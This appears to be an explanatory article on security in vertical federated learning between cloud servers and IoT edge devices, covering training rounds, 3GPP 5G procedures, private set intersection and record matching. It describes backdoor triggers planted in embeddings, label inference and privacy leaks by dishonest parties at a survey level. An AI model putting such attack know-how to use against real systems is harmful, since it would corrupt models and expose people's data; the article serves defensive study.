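# Security of vertical federated learning across cloud and IoT edge devices

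## How vertical federated learning divides a model between cloud and edge

In vertical federated learning, several parties train one machine-learning model together, each holding different facts about the same people, devices or events. The parties keep their raw records and exchange only numbers that parts of the model compute from those records. The method is a branch of federated learning, which the textbook *Federated Learning* (Jung, 2026) presents as a family of techniques for training models where the data arise instead of gathering the data first. The survey *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang et al., 2022) traces federated learning to a 2016 Google proposal in which a central server coordinated millions of phones. Researchers soon adapted it for small groups of organisations.

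In cloud and Internet of Things (IoT) settings, the parties that hold the features (the input values a model uses to predict) are usually edge nodes, which are computers near the sensors, phones or machines that produce the data. A cloud or edge server usually holds the labels (the known answers the model learns to predict). Chen, Du and colleagues (2023) give a credit-scoring example in *Universal Adversarial Backdoor Attacks to Fool Vertical Federated Learning in Cloud-Edge Collaboration*. A bank and a lending platform act as edge nodes and collect records of online purchases and phone spending from people's devices. An evaluation agency in the cloud combines what the two nodes send and decides who gets a loan. Neither node shares its records, but each runs a part of the model that nobody else can inspect, and the lending platform might profit if applicants with poor credit were approved.

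### One table, two ways to cut it

*HASSLE* (He and Chang, 2025) explains the difference between horizontal and vertical federated learning with a census table much like this one, where the task is to predict a person's income bracket.

| Holder if the cut runs between rows | Age | Employer | Education | Capital gain | Hours per week | Income in dollars (label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 25 | Private | 11th grade | 0 | 40 | 50,000 or less |
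| Party 1 | 38 | Private | High school | 0 | 50 | 50,000 or less |
| Party 2 | 28 | Local government | Associate degree | 0 | 40 | Over 50,000 |
| Party 2 | 44 | Private | Some college | 7,688 | 40 | Over 50,000 |
| *Holder if the cut runs between columns* | *Party 1* | *Party 1* | *Party 1* | *Party 2* | *Party 2* | *Party 2* |

In horizontal federated learning, the data is divided by rows, so the parties hold the same features for different samples. Each party has complete records, including labels, so it can train a whole model on its own and send the model's parameters to a server, which merges them with those from the other parties. Phones can use this method to jointly learn to predict the next word a user will type.

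Splitting a dataset between columns gives vertical federated learning, in which the parties hold different features of the same samples. Party 1 has the age, employer and education of all four people but no incomes to learn from. Party 2 has the incomes but only two features. NIST, the US standards institute, explains in *Data Distribution in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* that training two models separately and merging them later will generally not work in this case. The values that belong to the same person have to be linked during training. For instance, fifty working hours a week may point to a different income at 25 than at 44, and neither party sees both columns.

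The parties cannot choose between the two forms, because how the data is divided depends on which party collected what. Some systems contain both forms. NIST describes a fraud-detection task in which a payment network held the transactions and many banks each held account data for their own customers.

According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, horizontal learning may involve a vast number of devices, whereas vertical learning typically joins a handful of organisations, though exceptions are possible. An "edge node" in a paper can therefore be a company's whole system, as in the credit example, where each node represents a great many devices and has far more computing power than a sensor.

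### Who runs which part

Most recent security research concerns neural networks, though vertical versions of logistic regression and decision trees also exist. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, which vertical federated learning splits in two at a point called the cut layer. Every party with features runs a bottom model, made up of the early layers, on its own columns. The output for each sample is an embedding, a vector of numbers that summarises the party's features for the task. The active party, which has the labels, also runs the top model, made up of the later layers, which turns all the embeddings into a prediction. The other parties, called passive parties, contribute features but have no labels.

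Before training, the parties agree on the architecture and on how to reward contributions. They must also match their records, a step called entity alignment, so that row 7 at the bank and row 7 at the lending platform describe the same customer. They usually do this with private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that finds the IDs the parties share without exposing the rest. The protocol still reveals the shared IDs, which carries risks.

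### One round of training

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and *VFLIP* (2024), a paper on defences, describe essentially the same sequence for a single round.

1. The active party picks a small batch of sample IDs and sends the list to every passive party.
2. Each party $k$ looks up its own features $x_k$ for each sample and computes the embedding $h_k = f_k(x_k)$, where $f_k$ is its bottom model. It sends $h_k$ to the active party.
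3. The active party joins the embeddings, most simply end to end, and feeds them to the top model $g$, which gives the prediction $\hat{y} = g(h_1, \dots, h_K)$.
4. The active party compares $\hat{y}$ with the true label $y$ and computes the loss $\ell(\hat{y}, y)$, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. It then adjusts the top model's parameters to lower the loss.
5. For each party the active party computes $\partial \ell / \partial h_k$ and sends it back. This returned gradient has one entry for every number in the embedding, and each entry tells how the loss would change if that number rose slightly.
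6. Each party adjusts the parameters $\theta_k$ of its own bottom model.

The last step relies on the chain rule of calculus. Over a batch of samples $i$ with total loss $L$, party $k$ computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{i,k}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{i,k}}{\partial \theta_k}$$

and moves its parameters a small step in the opposite direction, $\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta \, \partial L / \partial \theta_k$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Party $k$ can work out the second factor alone, since it knows its own model and data. The first factor is the returned gradient, and computing it takes the labels and the top model, which only the active party has.

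Round after round, the parties work towards one joint objective. With $N$ aligned samples, $K$ parties with features, and $\varphi$ for the parameters of the top model, it reads

$$\min_{\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K, \varphi} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big( g(f_1(x_{i,1}; \theta_1), \dots, f_K(x_{i,K}; \theta_K); \varphi), \; y_i \big)$$

This is the objective of an ordinary neural network. In vertical federated learning, however, each party $k$ keeps $\theta_k$, and the active party keeps $\varphi$ and the labels, so no participant ever holds the whole model.

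Embeddings cross the cut layer to the active party and carry information about features, while the gradients returned to the passive parties carry information about labels. In the protocol that the survey by Liu and colleagues treats as basic, both are sent as plain numbers that the recipient can read and store. *PubSub-VFL* (2025), a paper on efficiency, describes how computers on both sides wait for each other's results in synchronous training, so a slow edge node can delay every party.

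### Every party has to take part in each prediction

Horizontal training gives each participant a full copy of the model that it can use alone, whereas after vertical training each party still holds only its own part. To score a new loan applicant, the active party must send the applicant's ID to every passive party, collect an embedding from each, and run the top model on the result.

This dependence makes much of the data unusable when features are often missing. In *Vertical Federated Learning with Missing Features During Training and Inference*, Valdeira, Wang and Chi (2024) give an example with three parties, each of which has its features for any given sample with an independent probability of 0.5. Only $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, of the samples are then complete enough to use. If one party leaves permanently, the standard model stops working. The paper's method averages whichever embeddings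 are available and trains the model on randomly chosen combinations of parties, so it works with any subset. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, it improved accuracy by 19.3% when each of four feature blocks was present half the time. Other researchers use the jointly trained model to train a smaller one that the active party can run by itself. Attack studies mostly assume the standard design, in which every party must respond.

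This gives a dishonest passive party a second opportunity to attack. In horizontal learning, an attacker has to make a lasting change to the shared model, because other people will run it later without the attacker's help. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is the Trigger Essential?* that a passive party in vertical learning can change the embedding it sends during prediction. Removing a suspected party is also harder because, according to Zhao and colleagues, the remaining parties would typically have to rebuild the system from scratch.

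### Where designs differ

Which attacks work depends partly on whether the top model has any parameters to train. In some designs it only adds up the parties' outputs and converts the sum into probabilities. Suppose the model assigns three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second class is correct. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the returned gradient is the vector of probabilities minus the correct answer, (0, 1, 0), which gives (0.5, −0.7, 0.2). Only the entry for the true class is negative, so any passive party can identify the label. He and Chang show that even one trained layer with weight matrix $w$ changes the returned gradient to $w^\top(s - y)$, where $s$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ the correct answer. The passive party then sees a mixture of weight vectors it does not know, so the label information is still there but is harder to extract.

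Active parties also differ in whether they have features of their own. An insurer with customer records can run its own bottom model, so part of the top model's input is outside the passive parties' control. A cloud server that has only labels gets all of the top model's input from passive parties. How the active party merges the embeddings seems to matter less, at least for accuracy. *Vertical Federated Learning for Failure-Cause Identification in Disaggregated Microwave Networks* (2025), where a central server holds the labels, reports only slight differences between concatenating the embeddings and the alternatives.

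The cut layer can be placed late, which leaves most layers with the feature holders, or early, which moves them to the active party. In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, to estimate how strongly each layer's output relates to the labels. Across five image datasets, the highest value in the top model was between 13 and 307 times the highest value in the bottom models. They conclude that bottom models mostly extract features while the top model maps them to labels, and they propose an earlier cut as a defence against parties that try to infer labels.

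Their estimates of how much information a layer contains about the true label also rise from layer to layer inside a single bottom model. This cannot be literally correct, because a layer that computes its output from a party's features cannot contain more information about the label than those features do. The accompanying proof avoids this problem by assuming that the label depends on the features only through the layer's output. The estimates make better sense as a sign of how easily the label can be read from a layer, which is the more useful quantity for an attacker.

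Papers use the names for these designs inconsistently. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, "splitVFL" means that the top model is trainable and "aggVFL" means that it only aggregates, with a subscript *c* for systems whose active party has no features. *EASTER* (Wang, Gai and colleagues, 2023) follows that usage. Both 2026 papers by Liu and co-workers, *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks* and *Is the Trigger Essential?*, cite the survey for the terms but use them to distinguish systems by whether the active party has features. In these papers, "aggVFL" means that the active party has only labels, and the top model is trained. *BadVFL* (2023), a paper on backdoors, uses the terms "with" and "without" model splitting instead. A result for "aggVFL" may therefore concern a top model that leaks labels or one that does not, and readers can tell which only from a description of the system.

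### Curious parties, malicious parties and backdoors

Security researchers classify dishonest participants by whether they follow the protocol. An honest-but-curious party, as the survey defines it, follows the protocol but tries to learn other parties' private data from what it legitimately receives. A malicious party departs from the protocol, for example by sending embeddings that its bottom model never produced. Either side can be curious, and Wang and colleagues assume that the passive party tries to infer labels and the active party tries to infer private information from the embeddings.

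An attacker may also switch roles. The one in *Is the Trigger Essential?* behaves correctly throughout training, when it only records its own embeddings, and turns malicious when the finished system makes predictions. The line between honest-but-curious and malicious is not always clear. Chen and colleagues call their attacker honest-but-curious and say that it strictly adheres to the protocol, yet it tampers with its own training features. Its messages still have the right form and arrive at the right time, so whether it breaks the protocol depends on whether the rules require truthful data or only govern the exchange of messages. Such a party is malicious in the ordinary sense of the word, and the active party would have trouble detecting the tampering because it never sees raw features.

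The tampering in that case is meant to plant a backdoor. NIST (2025), in its guide to attacks on machine learning, defines backdoor poisoning as an attack in training that makes a model misclassify samples containing a particular pattern, the trigger. The guide gives BadNets, from 2017, as the first example. In that attack, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a class of its choice, so the model learns to associate the patch with that class. A passive party in vertical learning cannot use this method directly because it has no labels to change. It can, however, put a trigger into its raw features or its embeddings, and later add the same trigger to any sample it wants the system to misjudge. The lending platform could mark records during training and then send the same mark with a bad applicant's data.

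An effective backdoor goes unnoticed when it is not triggered, so researchers report two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked samples from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Main task accuracy is the model's accuracy on clean samples, and a marked drop in it would alert the active party to a problem.

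## Where IoT and mobile networks use feature-split learning

Vertical federated learning can connect companies, sensors or parts of a mobile network. These settings differ in who holds the labels, who might gain from cheating and how close the system is to everyday use.

### Companies that collect data from devices

In the credit example from Chen and colleagues, the bank and the lending platform are the passive parties, and the cloud agency's labels could be records of who repaid earlier loans.

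An insurer and a maker of wearable devices could divide the work differently. The maker has measurements of heart rate, sleep and exercise. The insurer has customer records and knows which customers later made claims, so it is the active party. Customers' watches only upload measurements to the maker's servers, which compute the embeddings for training. A customer who tampers with a watch can therefore falsify only one person's data, while a dishonest maker or an intruder in its servers can change every customer's embeddings.

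The maker might want to know who has made a claim, and the insurer might want the health measurements behind the embeddings. However, the companies know each other's identity and would normally have a contract, so a company that leaves evidence of cheating risks a lawsuit and the loss of a partner. That threat probably deters sabotage more than snooping, because an honest-but-curious party leaves no evidence.

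Both arrangements are illustrations of what companies could do. Chen and colleagues tested their backdoor in an experiment, not on a lender's working system.

### Sensors that observe the same object

In vertical federated edge learning, the parties are devices at the edge of a wireless network, and a nearby server, often at a base station, is the active party. For example, several radio sensors in a room might send out signals and record the reflections from a moving person. One sensor faces the person and another has a side view, so each records a different part of the same movement. The server has the labels, such as "walking" or "falling".

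A sample here is a moment in time, so entity alignment depends on clocks rather than customer IDs. If one sensor's clock runs late, the server combines embeddings from different moments. A dishonest sensor could cause the same mismatch by delaying its messages without changing their values. Radio noise can also distort embeddings from honest sensors, which makes small deliberate changes harder to detect.

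Who might be dishonest depends on who owns the sensors. If one organisation owns them all, it doesn't need to keep one sensor's data private from another, and it sends embeddings mainly because they use less radio capacity than raw recordings. The most likely attacker is an outsider who has taken over a sensor, perhaps through physical access. If different households or firms own the sensors, they may also want to protect their recordings from the server and from each other.

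Devices in such a network may move, run out of power or lose their connection, so a server in a fixed place can lose contact with some of the feature holders. Valdeira and colleagues studied this problem of missing embeddings. One response is to choose the server's location based on which devices can currently reach it, and to move the role when the network changes. This choice affects security as well as speed, because the machine acting as the server receives everyone's embeddings. If an ordinary device takes over the role, its owner gains the active party's view of the other devices' data, and the labels have to move to that device too.

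Vertical federated edge learning is still a research design, which its developers test mainly in simulation.

### Vertical learning in the 5G core

3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that specifies mobile networks, included detailed procedures for vertical federated learning in Release 19 of its 5G specifications. The procedures apply to the core network, the part behind the radio antennas that manages subscribers and connections. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (2025), a survey of this work, classifies federated learning as a network function that supports AI, rather than as AI that makes the network run better.

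Two kinds of software take part. A network data analytics function (NWDAF) collects measurements across the operator's network and turns them into statistics and predictions, for example about congestion or device movement. An application function (AF) represents a service that uses the network, such as a video platform. A trusted AF has direct access to the core, while an untrusted AF, typically run by an outside company, has to go through a gateway called the network exposure function (NEF). Phones and IoT devices are usually the samples and do no training themselves.

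3GPP's *Architecture enhancements for 5G System (5GS) to support network data analytics services* (2024), a working draft, shows how data about one device can be spread over several holders. To predict how well a service works for its users, a network data analytics function (NWDAF) can collect the device's location, bit rate and packet delay from the core network. An application function (AF) can supply its own measurements, including the quality users experienced. Normally the AF sends these measurements to the NWDAF, but with vertical learning it could keep them and send only embeddings.

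### Who may be server or client

3GPP calls the active party the "VFL server" and the passive parties "VFL clients".

The July 2026 edition of *Network Data Analytics signalling flows*, a 3GPP specification published by the European standards body ETSI, restricts who can fill these roles.

| Server (active party) | Permitted clients (passive parties) | What an untrusted AF receives |
|---|---|---|
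| NWDAF | NWDAFs, trusted AFs and untrusted AFs | As a client, training information such as gradients |
| Trusted AF | NWDAFs only | Nothing, since it cannot take part |
| Untrusted AF | NWDAFs only | As the server, embeddings that NWDAFs compute from the operator's data |

An AF cannot be a client of another AF. Some introductory sentences in the specification could be read as allowing this, but the notes to the individual steps rule it out. Two outside companies therefore cannot use these procedures to train a model on their own. A bank and a lending platform, for example, could both be clients, but the operator's NWDAF would have to be the server.

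An outside company acting as a client could try to infer the operator's labels or plant a backdoor. One acting as the server could try to reconstruct the operator's subscriber data, which may include where subscribers have been. The operator could also try to learn about the AFs' customers from the embeddings its NWDAF receives, which the AFs compute from their customers' data.

### From finding partners to making predictions

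NWDAFs and trusted AFs first register with the network repository function (NRF), the core's directory. Each entry lists the Analytics IDs the function supports and whether it can act as a server or a client. An Analytics ID names the kind of analysis, such as "Service Experience", so a client can tell roughly what the model predicts. An AF that acts as the server may also use non-standard IDs if the NWDAFs it works with support them. For an untrusted AF, the operator enters the details in the NEF, which passes them to the NRF.

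After finding suitable clients, the server checks whether they have the necessary data. In 3GPP's draft version, the server sends each client a suggested list of sample IDs, optionally with a time window and a minimum number of samples. Each client replies with the IDs it can accept, and the server keeps those common to all selected clients. Clients can choose whether to disclose which features they can use.

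This step is a form of entity alignment. Many vertical systems would use private set intersection for it, but the draft describes an exchange of lists, so a client can see the IDs of people or devices on the server's list even if it has no data about them. When 3GPP wrote the draft, it had not yet decided whether the NEF should do part of the matching.

Training then follows much the same loop as in other vertical systems until, for example, the loss falls below a threshold or the server reaches a maximum number of iterations. The draft specifies that messages in both directions contain separate information for each sample. This matters for security because a gradient for one sample can reveal much more about its label than an average over many samples.

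For predictions, each client uses a correlation ID to identify which of its stored models to use. In Release 19, the same functions that trained the model must make predictions with it. A client that planted a trigger during training will therefore also take part in prediction, when it can activate the trigger.

### What a request carries and how user IDs change

A request for training or prediction includes the Analytics ID. It can also include an interoperability indicator, which helps the parties confirm that their parts of the model will work together. If the client is an external AF, the request also names it. Other parameters, such as the correlation ID and the longest acceptable response time, control the training.

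Requests that cross the operator's boundary also need their user IDs translated. Inside the core, each subscriber has a permanent identifier called a SUPI. Outside companies use a public identifier, the GPSI, which can be a phone number. When an untrusted AF is the server, it sends a list of GPSIs to the NEF. The NEF replaces them with the matching SUPIs, forwards the request to the NWDAFs, and changes the SUPIs in their replies back to GPSIs. It converts IDs similarly when an untrusted AF is a client. The ETSI text keeps this arrangement.

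The NEF also hides the identity of the operator's own equipment by giving each NWDAF a temporary external name, so that the AF can address it without learning its internal identifier.

These conversions hide the permanent identifiers but cannot hide who is in the training data. An AF has to link each sample to one of its customers so that it can match its own records to the embeddings. If the AF proposes a list of customers and the operator's NWDAFs accept some of them, this also reveals to the AF that the operator has suitable data about those people.

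### The threats that 3GPP studied

3GPP's *Study on security aspects of Core Network Enhanced Support for AIML* (TR 33.784) examined the risks before 3GPP wrote the security rules. Its October 2024 draft covers three problems in vertical federated learning.

The first risk is that an unauthorised client or external server might join and harm the resulting model. Even after authorisation, an NWDAF might reveal internal details of the network to an outside AF.

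Sample alignment creates a privacy problem because the lists contain user IDs. According to the study, one application function (AF) might obtain the IDs of users that another AF serves. This could matter to competing companies that are clients of the same operator and want to keep their customer lists private.

Finally, an attacker might interfere with messages between the parties. Forging or altering values could make the model less accurate, and replaying old messages could disrupt training. An attacker who only reads the messages could use the results to train their own model.

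The draft lists 17 candidate solutions. Judging by their titles, four deal with location services, a separate topic in the same study. Of the other 13, six concern authorisation, six the privacy of identifiers and sample alignment, and one the protection of messages in transit. None of the titles refers to an authorised participant that sends harmful values.

### What the 5G security rules protect

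The resulting rules are in clause X.12 of 3GPP's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G system* (TS 33.501, 2026). Authorisation relies on access tokens, which are digital passes that the NRF issues for a particular service. If an NWDAF is the server and an external AF is a client, the process works as follows.

1. The NWDAF asks the NRF for a token and states the Analytics ID and the AF it wants to contact.
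2. The NRF checks whether the NWDAF may use this service. If so, it issues a token, which can contain the Analytics ID and the identity of the AF.
3. The NWDAF sends its request and the token to the NEF.
4. The NEF compares the Analytics ID in the token with the one in the request. If the token also names an AF, the NEF checks that too.
5. The NEF forwards the request to the AF, which decides under its own policy whether to accept.

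When the external AF is the server, the NEF first checks whether the operator's policy allows the AF to look for clients. The NEF later obtains a token on the AF's behalf, and the NWDAF verifies that token before taking part. A company with permission for one kind of analysis therefore cannot use it to request another.

3GPP reuses the 5G core's existing protections for messages in transit. Network functions authenticate each other and normally communicate over TLS, the encryption protocol that also protects websites. Similar rules cover the link between the NEF and an external AF. These protections prevent eavesdroppers from reading the embeddings or gradients and let the recipient detect tampering. The encryption ends at the recipient, however, so the server's operator can still study every embedding the server receives, and a client's operator can study every gradient the client receives.

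The privacy rules prohibit the NEF from sending network functions' internal identifiers outside the operator's domain. The NEF can also convert permanent user IDs into external ones. Clause X.12 does not specify private set intersection or any other way for the parties to match their users without revealing their user lists to each other.

### Authorised members that send harmful values

These protections address the threats in the 2024 study, but they do not stop an authorised client from attacking the model. For example, the operator could approve a video platform as a client, and the platform could then send embeddings that contain a trigger. The platform's registration and the server's token would be valid, and TLS would deliver the harmful values unchanged. The study attributes damage to the model to unauthorised parties and network attackers, but an authorised client is at least as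 well placed to cause it.

The January 2026 version of 3GPP's clause X.12 still has no check on the values that an authorised member sends. The April 2025 draft that introduced the clause, 3GPP's *Living document for AIML_CN_SEC* (2025), already contained the tokens, the ID conversion and the encrypted connections. By January 2026, 3GPP had added more detailed instructions for comparing a token's contents with a request. A proposal by Huawei and HiSilicon, 3GPP's *Clarification on X.12* (2025), dealt with whether a token should include an unverified interoperability indicator. These changes make it clearer who may request which analysis from whom.

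In the published ETSI procedures, the server also combines the clients' training results without first screening them for suspicious values. It may then measure the whole model's performance, which could expose a client that sends useless data. This check would be much less likely to expose a backdoor, which barely affects performance on clean samples.

An operator can still add its own checks. The 3GPP architecture draft allows the server to estimate how much each client contributes to the model and store the result, but it leaves the method to the implementer. A high contribution does not prove that a client is honest, because a client with useful features can also plant a trigger.

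The same draft includes a procedure for rating untrusted AFs as data sources, so 3GPP has considered that an outside company might supply poor data. But the procedure is in the rules for ordinary data collection, not in the clause on vertical learning. Raw measurements are also easier to assess than embeddings. An operator can check a reported packet delay against its own records, but the numbers in an embedding have no fixed meaning outside the model that produced them.

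It is unclear how soon these questions will matter in practice. ETSI's *Application Function Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Services* (2026) defines the software interfaces through which an application function can offer training and predictions, as either a client or a server. These interfaces give equipment makers and application companies a common basis for building compatible products, but their publication does not show that any operator has put vertical learning into service.

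## What each party can read, alter and hide

An authorised 5G client can send harmful embeddings because no other party holds the features used to compute them. This applies to vertical federated learning in general and accounts for much of the risk added by splitting features between parties.

An organisation that pools all the data can inspect every value alongside the label and the other columns, although a supplier may still hand over false records and a single break-in exposes everything. In horizontal federated learning, the server sees no records, but it receives many updates of the same kind and can compare them. In vertical federated learning, the server receives one embedding per party for each sample, and each party computes its embedding from columns that the others usually lack.

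Yu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning*, give several reasons why vertical learning tends to leak more private information than horizontal learning. An embedding or a returned gradient belongs to one known sample, whereas a horizontal update usually blends many samples and training steps, and the server then averages it with other updates. Vertical parties also exchange these values at every training step and every prediction, so a curious party gets many observations of the same person.

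The usual privacy tools for horizontal federated learning do not apply directly to vertical federated learning. Secure aggregation, for example, lets a horizontal server learn the sum of its clients' updates without seeing any single one. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vertical client cannot compute an update alone, and that the global model may not be an average of the clients' models.

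### Exposure at each stage

The table assumes that the parties use encrypted connections but that each recipient can read the embeddings or gradients it receives.

| Stage | Participant | Can read | Can alter | Can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity alignment | Passive party | The IDs it shares with the others | Its ID list and the order of its rows | Invented IDs, or use of the wrong person's row |
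| Entity alignment | Active party | The shared IDs | Its ID list and the choice of samples | What the model will predict |
| Entity alignment | Outsider | Timing and size of messages | Delivery times, and clock signals if they lack protection | Interference that looks like a fault |
| Embeddings sent up | Passive party | Its own features and embeddings | Its own features and embeddings | False features or a backdoor trigger |
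| Embeddings sent up | Active party | Every party's embedding for each sample | How the top model uses them | Feature reconstruction |
| Embeddings sent up | Outsider | Timing and size of messages | Delivery times | Interference that looks like a fault |
| Gradients sent back | Passive party | Its own returned gradients | How its bottom model responds | Label inference |
| Gradients sent back | Active party | Labels, losses and all gradients | The gradients it returns | False gradients that draw out private features |
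| Gradients sent back | Outsider | Timing and size of messages | Delivery times | Interference that looks like a fault |
| Prediction | Passive party | Sample IDs and, in some designs, predictions | The embedding it sends | A trigger or another manipulated embedding |
| Prediction | Active party | All embeddings and the prediction | The result it reports | Feature reconstruction from new samples |
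| Prediction | Outsider | Predictions, if it can use the service | Its own queries | The purpose of those queries |

Neither side can check the other's messages by recomputing them. The active party lacks the private features needed to recompute an embedding, and a passive party lacks the labels and top model needed to recompute a gradient.

Designs differ in whether passive parties learn the predictions. *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) describes a channel that carries embeddings and predictions between each client and the server. Zhao and colleagues consider access to the top model's output incompatible with the normal division of knowledge. An attacker who sees predictions can change an embedding and observe whether the change worked.

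Encryption stops outsiders from reading the exchanged values but not from querying a public prediction service. Jin and colleagues consider outsiders who use predictions or published gradients to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set, an attack called membership inference. Yu and colleagues exclude this attack from their survey because entity alignment already reveals membership. That reason applies only to parties that took part in the alignment, since outsiders did not see its result.

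Some systems add a coordinator to handle alignment and secure communication. Either the active party or an outside server can play this role (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability*). An outside coordinator withholds some information from the active party, but every party then has to trust another organisation.

### Permanent control over part of the input

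Zhao and colleagues explain that a passive party always supplies part of the top model's input and can place a trigger directly in the embedding. Unlike someone trying to fool an ordinary image classifier, it doesn't have to get an altered image into the system or keep the image's pixels within a valid range.

This also makes the party hard to remove. The top model has learned weights for that party's embedding, and the other bottom models have adapted to its contribution. Excluding the party usually means rebuilding the system, so Zhao and colleagues consider limiting a backdoor's effect more useful than only detecting it. A model that works with any subset of parties, like the one Valdeira and colleagues trained for missing features, should be easier to repair.

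According to *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (2022), a party with few features might be unable to change a prediction even with the best possible embedding, because the top model may give that party little weight. An attacker can try to increase its weight by manipulating its embeddings during training, but the paper's method requires some samples that the attacker knows belong to the target class.

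### Why the median does not carry over

Suppose five phones in a horizontal system each report how much to change one shared parameter. Four send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a dishonest phone sends 50. The mean is 10.8, but the median is 1.0, so a server that uses the median largely ignores the attacker. The median works here because all five numbers refer to the same parameter and the honest phones roughly agree.

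Embeddings from different parties cannot be compared number by number. A bank may send 16 numbers about purchases and a lending platform 32 about phone spending. Even if both send 16, the bank's third number does not correspond to the platform's third. An unusual embedding may also be the most informative one, and discarding it would remove the only evidence from that party's features.

The numbers in an embedding do not even have a fixed meaning for one party. Let $h$ be its embedding and $W$ the weights that the top model's first layer applies to it. For any invertible matrix $R$,

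$$W h = (W R^{-1})(R h)$$

so the party could send $Rh$ instead, and a top model with weights $WR^{-1}$ would make exactly the same predictions. Many different sets of embeddings are therefore equally correct, and the active party has no outside standard for an honest one.

A median is possible in designs where each party sends class scores and the top model only adds them up, because the scores then refer to the same classes. Honest parties can still disagree for good reasons. If only the bank can see that an applicant has missed ten payments, taking the median of three parties' scores may discard the one score that reflects this decisive fact.

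### What the attacker lacks

A passive party knows only its own bottom model. It has no labels, so it cannot tell which samples belong to the class it wants to link to a trigger. Zhao and colleagues add that the active party need not disclose the task, so an attacker may not know what the classes mean or how many there are.

The active party sees every embedding, so it can compare parties without using a median, by learning which embeddings normally occur together and looking for combinations that do not fit. This should work best when the parties' features overlap, as with two sensors that monitor the same person. If one party's features are almost unrelated to everyone else's, the other embeddings are little help in predicting what that party should send.

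This wider view does not help a passive party that distrusts the active party, because the passive party sees only its own gradients and has nothing to compare them with.

### How parties match their records

The parties could match customers by exchanging hashes, which are scrambled codes computed from IDs. Because phone numbers and similar IDs are easy to list, an attacker can build a table of the hashes of every possible number in advance and look up the ones it receives. *A Survey on Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) warns that such tables can reveal who is in a dataset.

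Private set intersection avoids this. One common family of these protocols is based on Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which raising a number to a power is easy but recovering the exponent is very hard.

1. Party A chooses a secret number $a$, and party B chooses a secret number $b$. Both use the same hash function $H$.
2. A sends $H(x)^a$ for each of its IDs $x$.
3. B raises these values to the power $b$ and returns them in the same order. It also sends $H(y)^b$ for its own IDs $y$, in random order.
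4. A raises B's values to the power $a$. Since $H(x)^{ab} = H(x)^{ba}$, equal results mark the shared IDs, and A tells B which ones they are.

B cannot test a guessed phone number against A's first message because it does not know $a$. Each side does learn how many IDs the other submitted.

With more than two parties, a chain of two-party matches would reveal the intermediate overlaps. Yu and colleagues describe multi-party protocols that avoid this leak, including one that tolerates parties dropping out. They note that most two-party protocols assume that participants follow the rules. Stronger versions exist, but researchers found one of them insecure and had to repair it.

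Even a protocol that withstands malicious participants cannot verify that a submitted ID belongs to one of the submitter's real customers. A dishonest company could submit a million phone numbers of people it has never served and learn which of them are the other company's customers. Limiting list sizes makes this harder, and requiring proof of a customer relationship for each ID would too.

### What shared IDs reveal

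Standard private set intersection reveals the shared IDs to every party, as *Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership* (2021) points out. For example, an insurer learns which of its customers wear a certain device, and the device maker learns where those users are insured. If the active party is an addiction clinic, the list alone reveals a sensitive fact about each person on it.

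A small organisation is more exposed than a large one. Suppose a clinic with 2,000 patients matches its records with a phone company that serves most of the country. Nearly every patient will be in the overlap, so the phone company obtains almost the whole patient list. The clinic learns only about people it already treats. *Asymmetrical Vertical Federated Learning* (2020) addresses this imbalance by hiding the smaller party's IDs in a larger, obfuscated set, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues.

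Another solution is to train on the union of the ID lists. The 2021 paper on intersection membership uses a private set union protocol that aligns the rows without revealing which IDs the parties share. The parties then have to process more rows, and each generates synthetic data for people missing from its own records.

*IDCloak* (2025) hides which IDs the parties have in common. For each ID, every party receives one part of a number. The parts add up to zero if all parties have that ID and to a random value otherwise, so the parties can continue the calculation without any one of them learning whether the ID matched.

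Matching on several identifiers, such as an email address and a phone number, can leak more. *PrivacyGo* (2025), a paper on measuring advertising, reports that an existing public tool for this task lets participants learn the size of the overlap for any subset of IDs. Circuit-based protocols, which compare identifiers under encryption, can hide these sizes.

### When records do not match

Private set intersection needs identifiers that match exactly, which many datasets lack. *A Coupled Design of Exploiting Record Similarity for Practical Vertical Federated Learning* (Wu, Li and He, 2021) reports that only 27.3% of completed projects at the German Record Linkage Center used exact identifiers. The rest relied on details such as addresses, which people may write in different ways.

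Nock, Hardy and colleagues (2018), in *Entity Resolution and Federated Learning get a Federated Resolution*, studied how wrong matches affect linear models. Their analysis suggests that mistakes between classes do most of the damage. With labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1 and features $x_i$, such a model gets its information about the labels from the sum

$$\mu = \sum_i y_i x_i$$

If two people have the same label, swapping one party's features between them leaves $\mu$ unchanged. If their labels differ, the swap changes that party's part of $\mu$ by twice the difference between their features.

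To test this, Nock and colleagues split public datasets between two simulated parties, which matched records on a few shared columns. In the results below, each value in one party's copy of those columns had a 10% chance of being wrong.

| Dataset | Average share of matches across classes | Test error, correct matching | Test error, faulty matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope signals | Almost none | 21.14% | 21.19% |
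| Banknotes | 13.1% | 2.77% | 14.94% |
| Credit card customers | 15.0% | 23.26% | 41.87% |
| Blood donors | 17.4% | 39.72% | 35.83% |

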